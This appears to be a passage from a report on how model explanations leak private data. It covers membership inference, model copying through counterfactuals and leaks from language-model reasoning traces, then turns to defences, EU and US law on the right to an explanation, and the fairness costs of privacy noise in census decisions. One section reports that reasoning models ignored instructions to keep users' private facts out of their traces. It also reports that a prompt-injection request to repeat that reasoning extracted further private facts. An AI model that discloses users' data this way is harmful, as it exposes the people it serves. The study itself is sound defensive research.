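Later attacks are stronger. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) combined the variance with LiRA, a method that judges each record against what is typical for that record, whereas Shokri and colleagues had used one threshold for every record. Han Liu and colleagues, whose work Oksuz and colleagues review, used attributions to decide which parts of a photograph to alter, then recorded how the model's confidence fell. On CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs, this attack caught 2.2% to 3.7% of the training images at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. But a version that altered the photographs without using explanations also did much better than older attacks, so only part of the gain comes from the explanations.

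### How far the newest attack results can be trusted

In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tested 15 explanation methods on two photo collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on pictures of road signs. Their attack uses only the explanation to identify images the model was trained on. They first followed the usual procedure with seven of the methods on CIFAR-10, and identified between 0.07% and 0.52% of the training images at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which is close to guessing.

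The researchers then took the non-training images from a different source than the training images, ran the attack from 20 random starting points and reported the best result. With the same seven methods, the attack now identified 0.95% to 10.4% of the training images. These results are best treated as a worst case, because the attack may partly learn to tell the two image sources apart, and a real attacker couldn't know which of the 20 attempts worked best on the target. The attack still identified 0.93% to 8.95% of the training images when the attacker held none of them.

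The study disagrees with earlier work on two points. One concerns SmoothGrad, a method that averages the slopes over many slightly altered copies of the input. Shokri and colleagues' attacks on SmoothGrad did no better than guessing, but it leaked the most of the seven methods in the new tests on CIFAR-10. Since the attacks and datasets differed, SmoothGrad may well resist attacks that use a simple threshold but not those that learn from the whole explanation.

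Shokri and colleagues found that overfitting made their attacks more successful, so reducing it is a sensible precaution, but it is not enough by itself. Ben Hmida and colleagues improved a model's accuracy on new images from 45% to 80% and report that leakage hardly changed for six of the seven explanation methods. The exception was Grad-CAM++, which highlights regions of an image. For that method, the share of training images the attack identified dropped from 18% to 6.1%.

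### Working back to the applicant

An attacker may also try to recover the data used to produce an explanation. Ferry and colleagues note that such attacks harm a system's current users, whether or not their records were in its training data.

Suppose the lender's score were a weighted sum of the inputs and fell by 1.0625 points for every 1,000 dollars of debt above the average of 11,000 dollars. The SHAP value for debts is then −1.0625 × (debts − 11,000)/1,000. An attacker who sends in two invented applications with different debts can work out both the weight and the average from the two explanations. If the attacker later sees a letter in which the lender tells a real applicant that her debts lowered her score by 17 points, the attacker can divide 17 by 1.0625 to find that she owes 16,000 dollars more than the average, or 27,000 dollars.

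Oksuz and colleagues report that Toma and Kikuchi showed exact recovery of this kind is possible for linear models with exact SHAP values. For neural networks and other complicated models, the attacker has to estimate the relationship from many invented queries. Luo and colleagues demonstrated this on commercial services run by Google, Microsoft and IBM. They could generally recover important inputs better than unimportant ones, which is awkward because explanations are supposed to be most informative about the important inputs.

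Explanations can reveal a sensitive trait even when the model does not use it. Duddu and Boutet trained a program to guess a hidden trait from a person's attributions, and it still worked when the explained model did not use the trait, because other inputs were correlated with the trait. In a lending example from Allana and colleagues, a bank employee who reads that a 30-year credit history influenced a decision can tell roughly how old the customer is.

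The stranger needs somebody else's explanation to carry out these attacks. It might come from a hacked database, an intercepted message or a screenshot that the applicant shared when asking for advice. Limiting the number of queries per customer would do little to prevent this. The lender has to protect stored explanations as carefully as application forms.

### Counterfactuals and the decision boundary

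An applicant with debts of 27,000 dollars learns from a refusal that she owes too much. From the counterfactual "6,000 dollars less would have been enough", she learns that the limit for someone with her income and history is 21,000 dollars. Each counterfactual gives a point near the decision boundary, so a few hundred of them can reveal much of its shape.

Membership inference can use the distance between a person's record and the counterfactual. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from training records, so a large distance suggests that the record was used in training. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this attack, and Oksuz and colleagues report the results. It worked best on HELOC, a dataset on home equity credit, where it ranked a random training record above a random new one 67.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it identified 5.1% of the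 training records. In several tests on census and diabetes data, it performed close to guessing, as Shokri and colleagues' attack had on similar data.

*Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026) compares the same kind of attack with and without counterfactuals. The target was a neural network trained on 14,980 recordings of brain activity to tell whether a person's eyes were open. The attacker trained imitation models on separate data to learn how the network's outputs differ between records it was trained on and other records. The attacker correctly judged whether a record was in the training data 58% of the time without counterfactuals and 77% of the time with them. This is one of the clearer measurements of how much an explanation adds to the privacy risk, but the HELOC result suggests that the risk is smaller for credit data.

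Counterfactuals are also very useful for copying a model. Oksuz and colleagues describe work in which Aïvodji and colleagues sent 1,000 queries to a model of census incomes and built a copy that agreed with it on about 93% of cases. Khouna and colleagues reconstructed decision trees exactly, provided each counterfactual was the smallest change to the input that would change the prediction. They often needed far fewer queries than an earlier method. A company that checks for customers sending suspiciously many queries might not notice an attack this short.

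### Explanations that show past cases

An explanation by example can disclose a training record directly. Suppose the lender explains its decision to an applicant by showing her the past borrowers' records that most influenced it. Shokri and colleagues found that, with this type of explanation, the most influential record for someone in the training data is often their own. An attacker who enters a past borrower's details will therefore often be shown that borrower's record.

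They then tried to recover whole training sets. Random queries soon stopped producing new records, because a few unusual ones, such as mislabelled cases, influenced decisions almost everywhere. Their program therefore looked for inputs on which the records it had already found would have little influence. On data with many features it recovered almost the entire training set, and on simpler data a different search recovered a large part of it. (Unusual records are easier to find, which puts minorities at particular risk.)

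Some counterfactuals are past cases. To explain a refused loan, a program can return the most similar real person who got one, rather than invent a version of the applicant with lower debts. That person's combination of facts is plausible, but somebody who recognises her from her age, postcode and job can also read her income in the explanation. Allana and colleagues describe this attack, which Goethals and colleagues call explanation linkage. Invented counterfactuals resist it better, but they are somewhat less plausible and take more computing time.

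### What a readable model gives away

Publishing a readable model removes the need for separate explanations, but the model summarises its training data. For example, a decision tree may show how many past borrowers reached each end point. Suppose one end point covers a single borrower, who had an income above 150,000 dollars, debts above 100,000 dollars and less than a year in the job, and who defaulted. A neighbour who knows that a man fits this description and once borrowed from the lender can learn from the tree that he defaulted. Unlike an online service, a published tree also lets attackers test as many people as they like without anyone noticing.

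Naretto and colleagues found that membership inference worked better on decision trees than on black-box models, according to Allana and colleagues. It also worked better on readable models that imitate a black box, especially if the black box was overfitted. So a lender that publishes a simple imitation of its secret network could expose its borrowers more than if it let people query the network.

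How much a tree leaks depends on how it was built and how large it is. Ferry and colleagues measured how much trees and rule lists reveal about their training data. Models built by standard greedy methods, which choose one question at a time without looking ahead, revealed more than models built by methods that search for the best overall solution. This favours searches like the one Jo and colleagues used for small, fair trees. A list of three rules without counts contains only a handful of numbers, so it cannot reveal much about 10,000 borrowers. The risk grows as a tree gets deeper and its end points cover fewer people.

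### Private facts in reasoning traces

If a language model handles the application, its reasoning trace may look like an explanation that is already written, but the trace can also repeat any information about the applicant that the model has processed.

*Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 invented people, each with 26 facts such as name, age and health conditions. Language models acted as the person's assistant in eight situations, including booking a restaurant and seeing a doctor, and had to decide whether to share each fact. For example, a model should share the person's age with a doctor but not with a restaurant. The researchers instructed the models to write placeholders in their reasoning instead of the facts.

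The models rarely complied. Seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in at most about 1% of their traces, and the eighth, DeepSeek-R1, did so in 5%. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of traces contained at least one private fact.

Green and colleagues read 100 reasoning traces and 100 final answers that contained leaks to find out why the leaks occurred. In the traces, 74.8% of leaks were direct recollection. For example, when asked about the user's age, the model wrote the age down while considering whether to share it. Another 16.5% involved recalling several facts at once.

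Leaks in the final answers had more varied causes. In 39.8% of cases the model misjudged what the situation called for, in 15.6% it treated the fact as less sensitive than others, and in 10.9% it treated whoever was asking as trustworthy. Only 9.4% came from the model continuing its reasoning in the answer. A company that hides its model's reasoning traces would therefore still have most of the leaks in the answers.

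When Green and colleagues made three models reason for about 1,050 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 175, the share of reasoning traces with private facts rose by 12 percentage points. But the share of answers free of inappropriate disclosures also rose, by 10 points, partly because the models withheld more facts, including ones they should have shared.

Hidden reasoning traces can also leak personal data. Green and colleagues used prompt injection, adding an instruction that asked the models to repeat their reasoning. In 24.7% of cases, this extracted at least one private fact that a similar attack on the models' instructions had missed. The tests used invented people and openly available models from early 2025 or before, and newer models may follow instructions about their reasoning better. Still, a lender that keeps traces for auditors should assume that they contain the applicant's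 file.

### Blurring the explanation

The easiest defence is to alter the explanation before anyone sees it. For methods without adjustable settings, Ben Hmida and colleagues limit extreme values, set small ones to zero and add random noise. The refused applicant's attributions were −17 for debts, −9 for missed payments, −3 for time in the job and +5 for income. A limit of 10 would change −17 to −10, and a cut-off of 4 would change −3 to zero. After noise is added, she might see −11, −8, +1 and +4.

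Both she and an attacker can learn less from these numbers. They add up to 64%, although her real score was 54%, and they make her missed payments look almost as important as her debts.

For methods that do have settings, the program searches for safer settings. SHAP, for example, can divide a picture into fewer, larger regions. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 training images that the attack identified at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. It gives results with the usual settings, after these changes, and with unchanged explanations but a model retrained with DP-SGD, the standard method of private training.

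| Explanation method | Usual settings | Altered explanations | Private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map (slope for each pixel) | 5.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 10.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| SHAP | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LIME | 10.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ProtoDash (typical examples) | 14.9% | 0.0% | 13.8% |
| Anchors (conditions that fix the answer) | 45.4% | 14.2% | 41.8% |

Ben Hmida and colleagues report a 46.5% to 95% reduction in leakage for an average loss of 3.3% in the usefulness of explanations. The 3.3% averages only the cases in which usefulness fell, with the largest loss at 8.4%. In most other cases, their measure of usefulness improved. That measure is stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A program that gave everybody the same explanation would be perfectly stable but useless, so the study does not establish that people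 could still learn from the altered explanations why the model decided as it did.

Noise also protects against some attacks better than others. Allana and colleagues found promising results for noise when the attacker tries to rebuild an image from its explanation. But in one study of model copying that Oksuz and colleagues review, adding simple noise to the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Copying a model involves collecting many explanations, and random errors tend to average out across them.

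### Private training and private explanations

Differential privacy offers a guarantee where blurring offers only test results. It limits how many training records any attack can catch:

share caught ≤ exp(ε) × false alarm rate + δ.

With a privacy budget ε of 1 and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, no attack can identify more than about 0.27% of the training records, however good the explanations are. With ε = 8, the budget behind the last column of the table, the formula gives no useful limit, so the 41.8% for Anchors is compatible with the guarantee. The low figures for SHAP and LIME are encouraging, but a better attack might raise them. This private training also made the model about 10% less useful, whereas altering the explanations did not change the model.

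Ezzeddine and colleagues tried stricter budgets on their brain-activity data:

| Privacy budget (ε) | Accuracy of the model | Attack without counterfactuals | Attack with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No private training | 96% | 58% | 77% |
| 10 | 90% | 57% | 68% |
| 5 | 88% | 38% | 74% |
| 3 | 87% | 27% | 79% |
| 1 | 82% | 26% | 43% |

The last two columns show how often the attacker was right. Counterfactuals helped the attacker at every privacy budget, and at ε = 3 they appear to undo the protection completely. But if half of the tested records came from the training data, an attacker who is right 26% of the time could be right 74% of the time by reversing every guess. The attack without counterfactuals was probably failing in some systematic way, so the size of the jump from 27% to 79% is doubtful.

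Private training might not protect these counterfactuals because its guarantee does not cover anything that uses the training records again. In this experiment, the program that produced the counterfactuals had also learned from those records, without any added noise. A lender that wants the guarantee to hold must either generate counterfactuals from the private model only or make the program that generates them private as well.

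The other option is to make each explanation private. Some explanation methods use the training records or similar data every time they run, and Patel and colleagues developed a version of one that adds noise as it fits a simple model around the applicant. But each explanation uses up some of the privacy budget. Under the simplest accounting these amounts add up, so if each explanation uses ε = 0.1, a lender with a total budget of 1 can explain only ten decisions, although it refuses 2,380 of every 10,000 applicants. More careful accounting allows more explanations within the same budget, and Patel and colleagues reuse earlier explanations for similar applicants, which uses no more of it. Private training avoids the problem because it uses the budget once, and the lender can then explain any number of decisions.

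Studies disagree about how privacy affects the quality of explanations. Ezzeddine and colleagues found that counterfactuals from private models required changes of about the same size as before, and the number of changes differed only slightly. Allana and colleagues cite work in which explanations became less faithful, in some cases more so for minority groups. Both findings can be true, because a counterfactual may require a modest change and describe the private model correctly even though that model is wrong more often than the one it replaced. Short, clear explanations are less useful when more of the decisions they explain are wrong, and at ε = 1 the brain-activity model made 18 errors per 100 cases instead of 4.

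Privacy and readability can also support each other. Nori and colleagues added differential privacy to explainable boosting machines, readable models that fit a separate curve for each input and add up the results. According to Allana and colleagues, the models kept good accuracy at strict privacy budgets, and people could correct errors caused by the noise that differential privacy adds. For example, if noise bent a curve so that a fourth missed payment raised a loan applicant's score, the lender would see the mistake and could correct it. In a large neural network, the same error would probably go unnoticed.

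### Saying less

A company can also give coarser explanations. For counterfactuals based on real people, Goethals and colleagues proposed k-anonymity, which makes each explanation fit at least k past cases instead of one. A loan applicant might read that people with debts between $15,000 and $22,000 got loans. This hides the individual but leaves the applicant unsure how much to repay. Berning and colleagues found that the protection worked only where the data contained many similar people, and that real privacy did not grow in proportion to k. For decision trees, a lender can require every end point to cover a minimum number of borrowers.

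Offering fewer counterfactuals also helps. Several different ones let the applicant choose the change easiest for her, but they show an attacker more of the decision boundary.

Refusing to explain decisions gives personal data limited protection, because an attacker who can query the model can calculate attributions without the company's help. Oksuz and colleagues cite several attacks that work this way. To prevent them, the company would also have to restrict access to its scores. Otherwise, the refusal would deny the applicant her explanation and only inconvenience a determined attacker.

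Removing private facts from a model's reasoning trace can change its answer. Green and colleagues let each model finish its reasoning, replaced every private fact in the trace with a placeholder and then asked for the answer. On average, the share of cases without an inappropriate disclosure rose by 3.1 percentage points, but the models' disclosure of facts they should have shared fell by 8.1 points. Privacy did not improve for DeepSeek-R1 and two other models. DeepSeek-R1 took the facts from its original instructions rather than from the edited trace.

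A lender could instead remove the personal facts from the trace after the model has answered and show the edited version only to auditors. This would not change the decision, but the applicant would need another explanation. Not seeing the trace may disadvantage her less than it seems, since the traces in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests gave neutral-sounding reasons for decisions that depended on race or gender.

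Allana and colleagues propose ten requirements for explanations that respect privacy. Six concern leaks. Explanations should not help anyone identify training records, infer sensitive facts, copy the model or infer properties of the whole training set, and they should not expose personal data either directly or through related facts. The other four are that only authorised people can see an explanation, and that it stays useful, arrives in reasonable time and complies with the law. The list gives a lender useful questions to ask, but several of the requirements conflict, and the review found no accepted measure of how private an explanation is. Until one exists, a lender has to test attacks on its own explanations, with and without the extra information, and decide whether the difference in results is acceptable.

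## The legal right to an explanation and its limits

A lender that gives vague explanations protects its past borrowers' privacy and its own formula, but tells a refused applicant less about why she didn't get the loan. In the EU, the GDPR gives the applicant a right to information about automated decisions, and regulators and courts, not the lender, ultimately decide how far other people's data or a company's secrets can limit that right.

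### When the right applies

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, they can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

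One company often calculates a score that another uses to make a decision. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq reports. A company also can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee approve what the software decides. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a case brought by four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

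### A refused phone contract

The leading case on what a company has to explain is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to explain the assessment. D&B had already told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. In October 2019 that court ruled that this was not enough for CK to understand her score.

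D&B provided nothing more after the ruling, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had done its duty. CK challenged the city's decision in a second court, which appointed an expert to work out what D&B owed her. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data D&B had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
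- the value D&B had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted D&B to hand over the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the rest.

The information D&B had given CK, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the actual assessment was that she could not pay 10 euros a month. So the court asked the CJEU how detailed the information had to be and whether CK had to be able to verify it. It also asked whether companies could show other people's data and trade secrets only to a court or regulator, and whether Austria could exclude access as a rule when it would compromise a business secret.

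### Why a formula is not enough

The CJEU first interpreted the word "meaningful". Some language versions of the GDPR use a word closer to "useful", others one closer to "relevant" or "important", and the judges decided that all these senses apply. They then reasoned that the right is meant to help people contest decisions, which people cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for them. The judges concluded that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, in a concise and intelligible form.

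On this test, a company can't satisfy the right by handing over a complex formula or by describing every step of the calculation, because most people could not use either to understand the decision. It also can't refuse on the grounds that its model is too complicated to explain. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. For a credit profile like CK's, the CJEU suggested that a counterfactual explanation could be enough, which would tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The judges left the Austrian court to decide whether this would be sufficient.

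The words "actually applied" set a higher standard than the draft ISO/IEC definition, which allowed a justification that had played no part in the decision. Explanations from a simpler model that only imitates the real one may not meet this standard. A counterfactual has an advantage because the lender can test it directly by entering the same application with lower debts and seeing whether its model approves the loan.

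### Who weighs secrecy against access

The CJEU ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give that information to the regulator or court instead of simply leaving it out. The regulator or court then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Austria's general exclusion for business secrets was incompatible with the GDPR because a member state cannot fix the result of that weighing in advance. Protecting others can limit the right of access, but it should not lead to a refusal of all information.

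This procedure allows an explanation to be checked without revealing other people's data to the person who asked for it. A court could compare CK's score with other people's and tell her whether D&B had used the same rule for all of them. However, a law firm writing on Mondaq expects further disputes about when and how companies should consult the regulator, and more work for regulators. If 5% of the 2,380 people the lender refuses in each batch of 10,000 asked for information the lender considered secret, the regulator would have to weigh 119 cases from one company.

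### What the lender would have to write

Suppose the lender operates in the EU and its neural network refuses applications without human involvement. If the applicant asks for an explanation, a letter like this would probably meet the CJEU's test:

> Our software refused your application without a human decision. It estimated a 54% chance that you would repay, and we lend at 70% or above. It used your income (45,000 dollars), your debts (27,000 dollars), your missed payments (two) and your time in your current job (one year). Your debts lowered the estimate most, followed by your missed payments and your short time in the job. If your debts had been 6,000 dollars lower and nothing else had changed, we would have approved the loan. You can give us your view, contest the decision and ask a member of staff to review it.

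The applicant can compare these figures with her own records. If she owes only 17,000 dollars, she can have the error corrected and ask the lender to decide again. The judgment doesn't settle how many counterfactuals the lender must offer. The lender probably doesn't have to tell her that clearing her missed payments and 3,000 dollars of debt would also have been enough, even if that would have been easier for her.

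The lender could normally keep the network's weights secret, since the CJEU accepted that an explanation need not disclose the full algorithm. The applicant also has no general right to the records of the 10,000 past borrowers. She might ask for other applicants' scores to check that the lender had treated her like everyone else, and if that check were needed, the lender would have to submit the scores to the regulator or court. The lender could not hide the network's use of her postcode or sex, because the right to an explanation covers which of her data went into the decision.

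The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested counterfactual explanations, which are easy to understand but also useful to anyone trying to copy the model.

### The AI Act and US refusal notices

Two other laws require explanations in different circumstances:

| | GDPR, Article 15 | EU AI Act, Article 86 | US Equal Credit Opportunity Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Fully automated, with significant effects | Based on a high-risk AI system's output, with significant adverse effects | Refusals of credit, whether or not software was involved |
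| Who explains | The company responsible for the data | The organisation using the system | The lender |
| What it explains | The procedure and principles applied to the person's data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The specific principal reasons |

Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers credit scoring, but it gives a right to an explanation only where other EU law does not already provide one. It would matter most if a loan officer made the final decision after reading the model's score, because the GDPR right might not apply in that case.

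Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. On June 29, the Council of the EU adopted a regulation that sets fixed application dates for parts of the AI Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). The main duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring now start on December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so applicants may be unable to rely on it before then.

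The US duty to explain credit refusals has been in force since the 1970s. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal, and it must either give its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. But under the official commentary on the rules, it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of employment" is an acceptable reason. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A refused applicant might therefore receive three short phrases about her debts, missed payments and employment, with no indication of what would have changed the result.

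Which reason counts as the main one can depend on the method. The commentary, written with points-based scoring in mind, lets a lender compare the applicant with the average applicant or with people who only just qualified. Compared with the average applicant, she lost 17 points for her debts and 9 for her missed payments, so her debts are the main reason. Suppose that people who only just qualified, with a score of 70%, had typically lost 12 points for debts and 1 for missed payments. Compared with them, she lost 5 more points for debts and 8 more for missed payments, so her missed payments are the main reason.

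The duty to give reasons remains in force because it is in the statute itself, but the removal of disparate impact from the main fair-lending regulation in 2026 made those reasons less useful to someone who suspects indirect discrimination.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. The Council failed to agree on a position in June 2026 after eight governments, led by Germany, asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an update from a trade association that welcomed the delay. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the governments agreed on a position on October 21, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council, so the existing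 rules still apply.

One change the Commission proposed would let companies refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. The Commission had in mind abuses such as asking for data in the hope of provoking a refusal and then claiming compensation, or offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. The CJEU has already accepted that even a single request can be abusive (Wery, 2026, *Droit d'accès*), so part of the change would write existing case law into the GDPR.

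The other change concerns when software may decide alone. At present, the possibility that a human could decide equally well can count against a company's claim that automation is necessary for a contract. Under the proposal, that possibility alone would no longer rule out automation. The lender could then automate its refusals more confidently, but applicants would keep their right to human review.

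Supporters argue that the package would give companies more legal certainty and reduce their costs. The Commission estimates that the whole package would save up to 5 billion euros by 2029, so the figure is a poor guide to the value of these two changes. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that Irish minister Thomas Byrne, whose government led the Council's negotiations, said the measures would boost competitiveness while keeping established policy goals.

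Critics think the changes would make automated decisions harder to challenge. Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed amendments to four past workplace cases. In one, six Uber drivers used their access rights to find out how the company's software handled matching, pricing and ratings, and an Amsterdam appeal court upheld claims for information in 2023. The study argues that, under the amendments, Uber could have objected that the drivers really wanted evidence for an employment dispute. In the case of the deactivated accounts, Uber could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary even though a person could have done the work.

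The Council has moved away from parts of the Commission's text. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, had objected that the Commission's version of Article 22 was no longer a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a Council draft that appeared to drop this rewrite. The Council of the EU's later draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated June 22, restored the wording of a right not to be subject to automated decisions. It also required a company to demonstrate that someone making an access request had an abusive intention. That answers part of the trade union study's objection, since wanting evidence for a dispute is not in itself abusive. But the draft's examples of abuse included using a right with the intention of adversely affecting a judicial procedure, and an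 employer facing a lawsuit might try to invoke that example. The draft also kept the change on human alternatives, so the study's concern about automated fraud detection still applied.

Some supporters of reform also dislike the Council's approach. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, complained that the Council cut the binding text, expanded the explanatory recitals and left more interpretation to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary.

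### What the letters could reveal about discrimination

A legally sufficient explanation can expose one kind of discrimination fairly easily. If the lender's model uses sex as an input, an honest list of the applicant's data will include it. But the applicant has to trust the list, and CK's case shows why that is a problem. The favourable information CK received did not match the assessment that led to her refusal.

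Indirect discrimination is much harder to see in a single letter. Even if the lender sent accurate letters about debts and missed payments to all 840 people it wrongly refused in its test batch, no single letter would show that repayers in group B faced twice the risk of a wrongful refusal. If a letter mentioned a postcode, the applicant could not tell from it how strongly that postcode was associated with group membership.

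Applicants could learn more by comparing letters. Suppose two people have the same income, missed payments and time in their jobs, but the lender tells one that she could have borrowed with debts of up to 21,000 dollars and the other that the limit was 24,000. Some other factor must explain the difference, and if people in group B repeatedly get the lower limit, that is evidence of possible discrimination, which the lender should have to explain. A consumer group could collect letters to look for this pattern. Its members would be using access requests to gather evidence, so the dispute over abusive requests affects fairness as well as privacy.

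Even a large collection of letters could not establish the lender's error rates, because it would include only refused people who had asked for an explanation and chosen to share it, and nobody would know which of them would have repaid. Applying the same debt limit to everyone would not show that the lender was fair either, because the limit could still exclude reliable borrowers more often in one group than in the other.

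A regulator is better placed to investigate because the GDPR lets it demand all the personal data and other information it needs for its tasks. It could therefore examine approvals as well as refusals. Under the procedure in CK's case, however, the regulator decides what one person may see, and it could do that correctly without comparing groups. To compare them, it would also need to know which applicants belonged to group B, which many lenders don't record.

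## Why privacy noise can cost small groups more

Suppose a regulator that compared the lender's two groups wants to publish how many people in each group repaid, without exposing any borrower. If it uses differential privacy with a privacy budget of ε = 0.1, the noise typically changes each count by about 10. That is 0.14% of the 7,200 repayers in group A but 1.7% of the 600 in group B.

An error of 1.7% rarely matters by itself, but governments and companies base decisions on such counts, and a small error can change the decision. Private training also limits what a model learns from each record and adds noise to it, which can harm groups with few or unusual records more than others.

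### Census counts, ballots and school funding

In *Fair Decision Making Using Privacy-Protected Data* (2019), Pujol, McKenna and colleagues simulated how noisy counts would affect real government decisions. The US Census Bureau was then preparing to use differential privacy for the 2020 Census. The researchers applied standard privacy methods to public data and did not test the Bureau's own system, so their figures show only what could go wrong.

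One decision is whether a county or similar area must provide election materials in a minority language. The Voting Rights Act requires them if more than 5%, or more than 10,000, of the area's voting-age citizens speak the language and have limited English, and the illiteracy rate among those citizens is above the national average. Pujol and colleagues took the 175 areas that qualified for the "Hispanic" language group and simulated 1,000 noisy releases at each privacy budget. At ε = 0.1, Maricopa County in Arizona, with over 4 million people, qualified in every release, while Knox County in Texas, with fewer than 4,000, qualified in only 63% of them. The noise was the same size in both counties, but Knox County was much closer to the threshold.

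A looser privacy budget mostly solved the problem. At ε = 10, every area got the right answer more than 95% of the time. At ε = 1, 92% of areas met that mark, but the worst-off area got the right answer only about 55% of the time.

A more sophisticated privacy method made the disparities worse. It adds noise to the total for a group of areas and then divides that total evenly among them. At ε = 0.01, this cut the error in the counts by 30%, but a few areas that qualified for the ballots never got them because the method had merged them with areas that didn't qualify. An agency that picks the method with the lowest average error can therefore make its decisions less fair.

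The government could also require the materials wherever the noisy counts leave a reasonable chance that an area qualifies. At ε = 1, this raised the worst-placed area's chance of a correct decision from 54% to 80%, but it also raised the expected number of areas providing materials unnecessarily from 334 to 870.

In school funding, small districts often gained. The federal government divides about $6.5 billion a year among school districts, mainly in proportion to their number of children from poor families. Noise can push a small count below zero, and the simulation changed negative counts to zero. For a district with one eligible child at ε = 0.1, the noisy count is negative about 45% of the time, and changing those results to zero raises the average count from 1 to 5.5. A district with 1,000 eligible children almost never gets a negative count, so its average stays at 1,000. The budget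 is fixed, so the small districts' extra money comes from the large ones.

In Michigan, the smallest districts received on average 1% more than their proper share at ε = 10, and about 500 times their share at the extremely strict ε = 0.001. The largest districts lost 0.001% at ε = 10 and 50% at ε = 0.001. Florida has fewer small districts, and its results changed less. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) calculated that some New York districts could receive up to $42,000 less than they should.

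The average gain does little to help a small district that needs a predictable budget, since the district with one eligible child would get nothing almost half the time. Better algorithms cannot fully prevent this. According to Pujol and colleagues, no differentially private method can reliably distinguish two counts that differ by less than about (1/ε) × ln(1/β), where β is the accepted chance of error. At ε = 0.1 and β = 5%, that is about 30 children.

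Noise can sometimes make a decision fairer. At some privacy budgets, Indian states' expected shares of parliamentary seats were more equitable with noisy population counts than with exact ones. Seats come in whole numbers, so using exact counts always rounds the same states' shares down, while using noisy counts sometimes rounds them up.

### The US ban on noise

The Census Bureau used differentially private noise for the 2020 Census. On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned the Bureau from adding noise to any new statistical product. The 2020 figures stay as they are. The order's preferred alternative is "coarsening", which means rounding figures, merging categories or reporting ranges. The Bureau may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains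 that noise had raised concerns that statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy.

Small groups are still at a disadvantage under the ban. If the regulator rounded the lender's counts to the nearest 50, each count could shift by up to 25, which is 0.3% of 7,200 but 4.2% of 600. Rounding is predictable, so Knox County would get the same result every time, but that result might be wrong. The Bureau acknowledges that coarsening and withholding data can reduce detail, especially for small areas and population groups.

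Data users expect this loss to be serious. *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), a critical guide from the Association of Public Data Users (APDU), notes that 33 Kansas counties have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants and that even county figures may become hard to publish. A school planner who needs the number of six-year-olds might get only a count for a five- or ten-year age group. The guide also argues that modern privacy methods are often more accurate than rounding.

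On August 4, the Bureau announced an indefinite delay to the 2025 one-year estimates from the American Community Survey, its main yearly survey of households. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, blamed the delay on the order in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. The Bureau has not decided how it will protect privacy in the 2030 Census, and plans to release trial data for comment in mid-2027. The administration has also proposed removing questions on race and ethnicity from that census, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census*. Without those questions, the census would provide no counts of racial groups.

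### How DP-SGD trains a model

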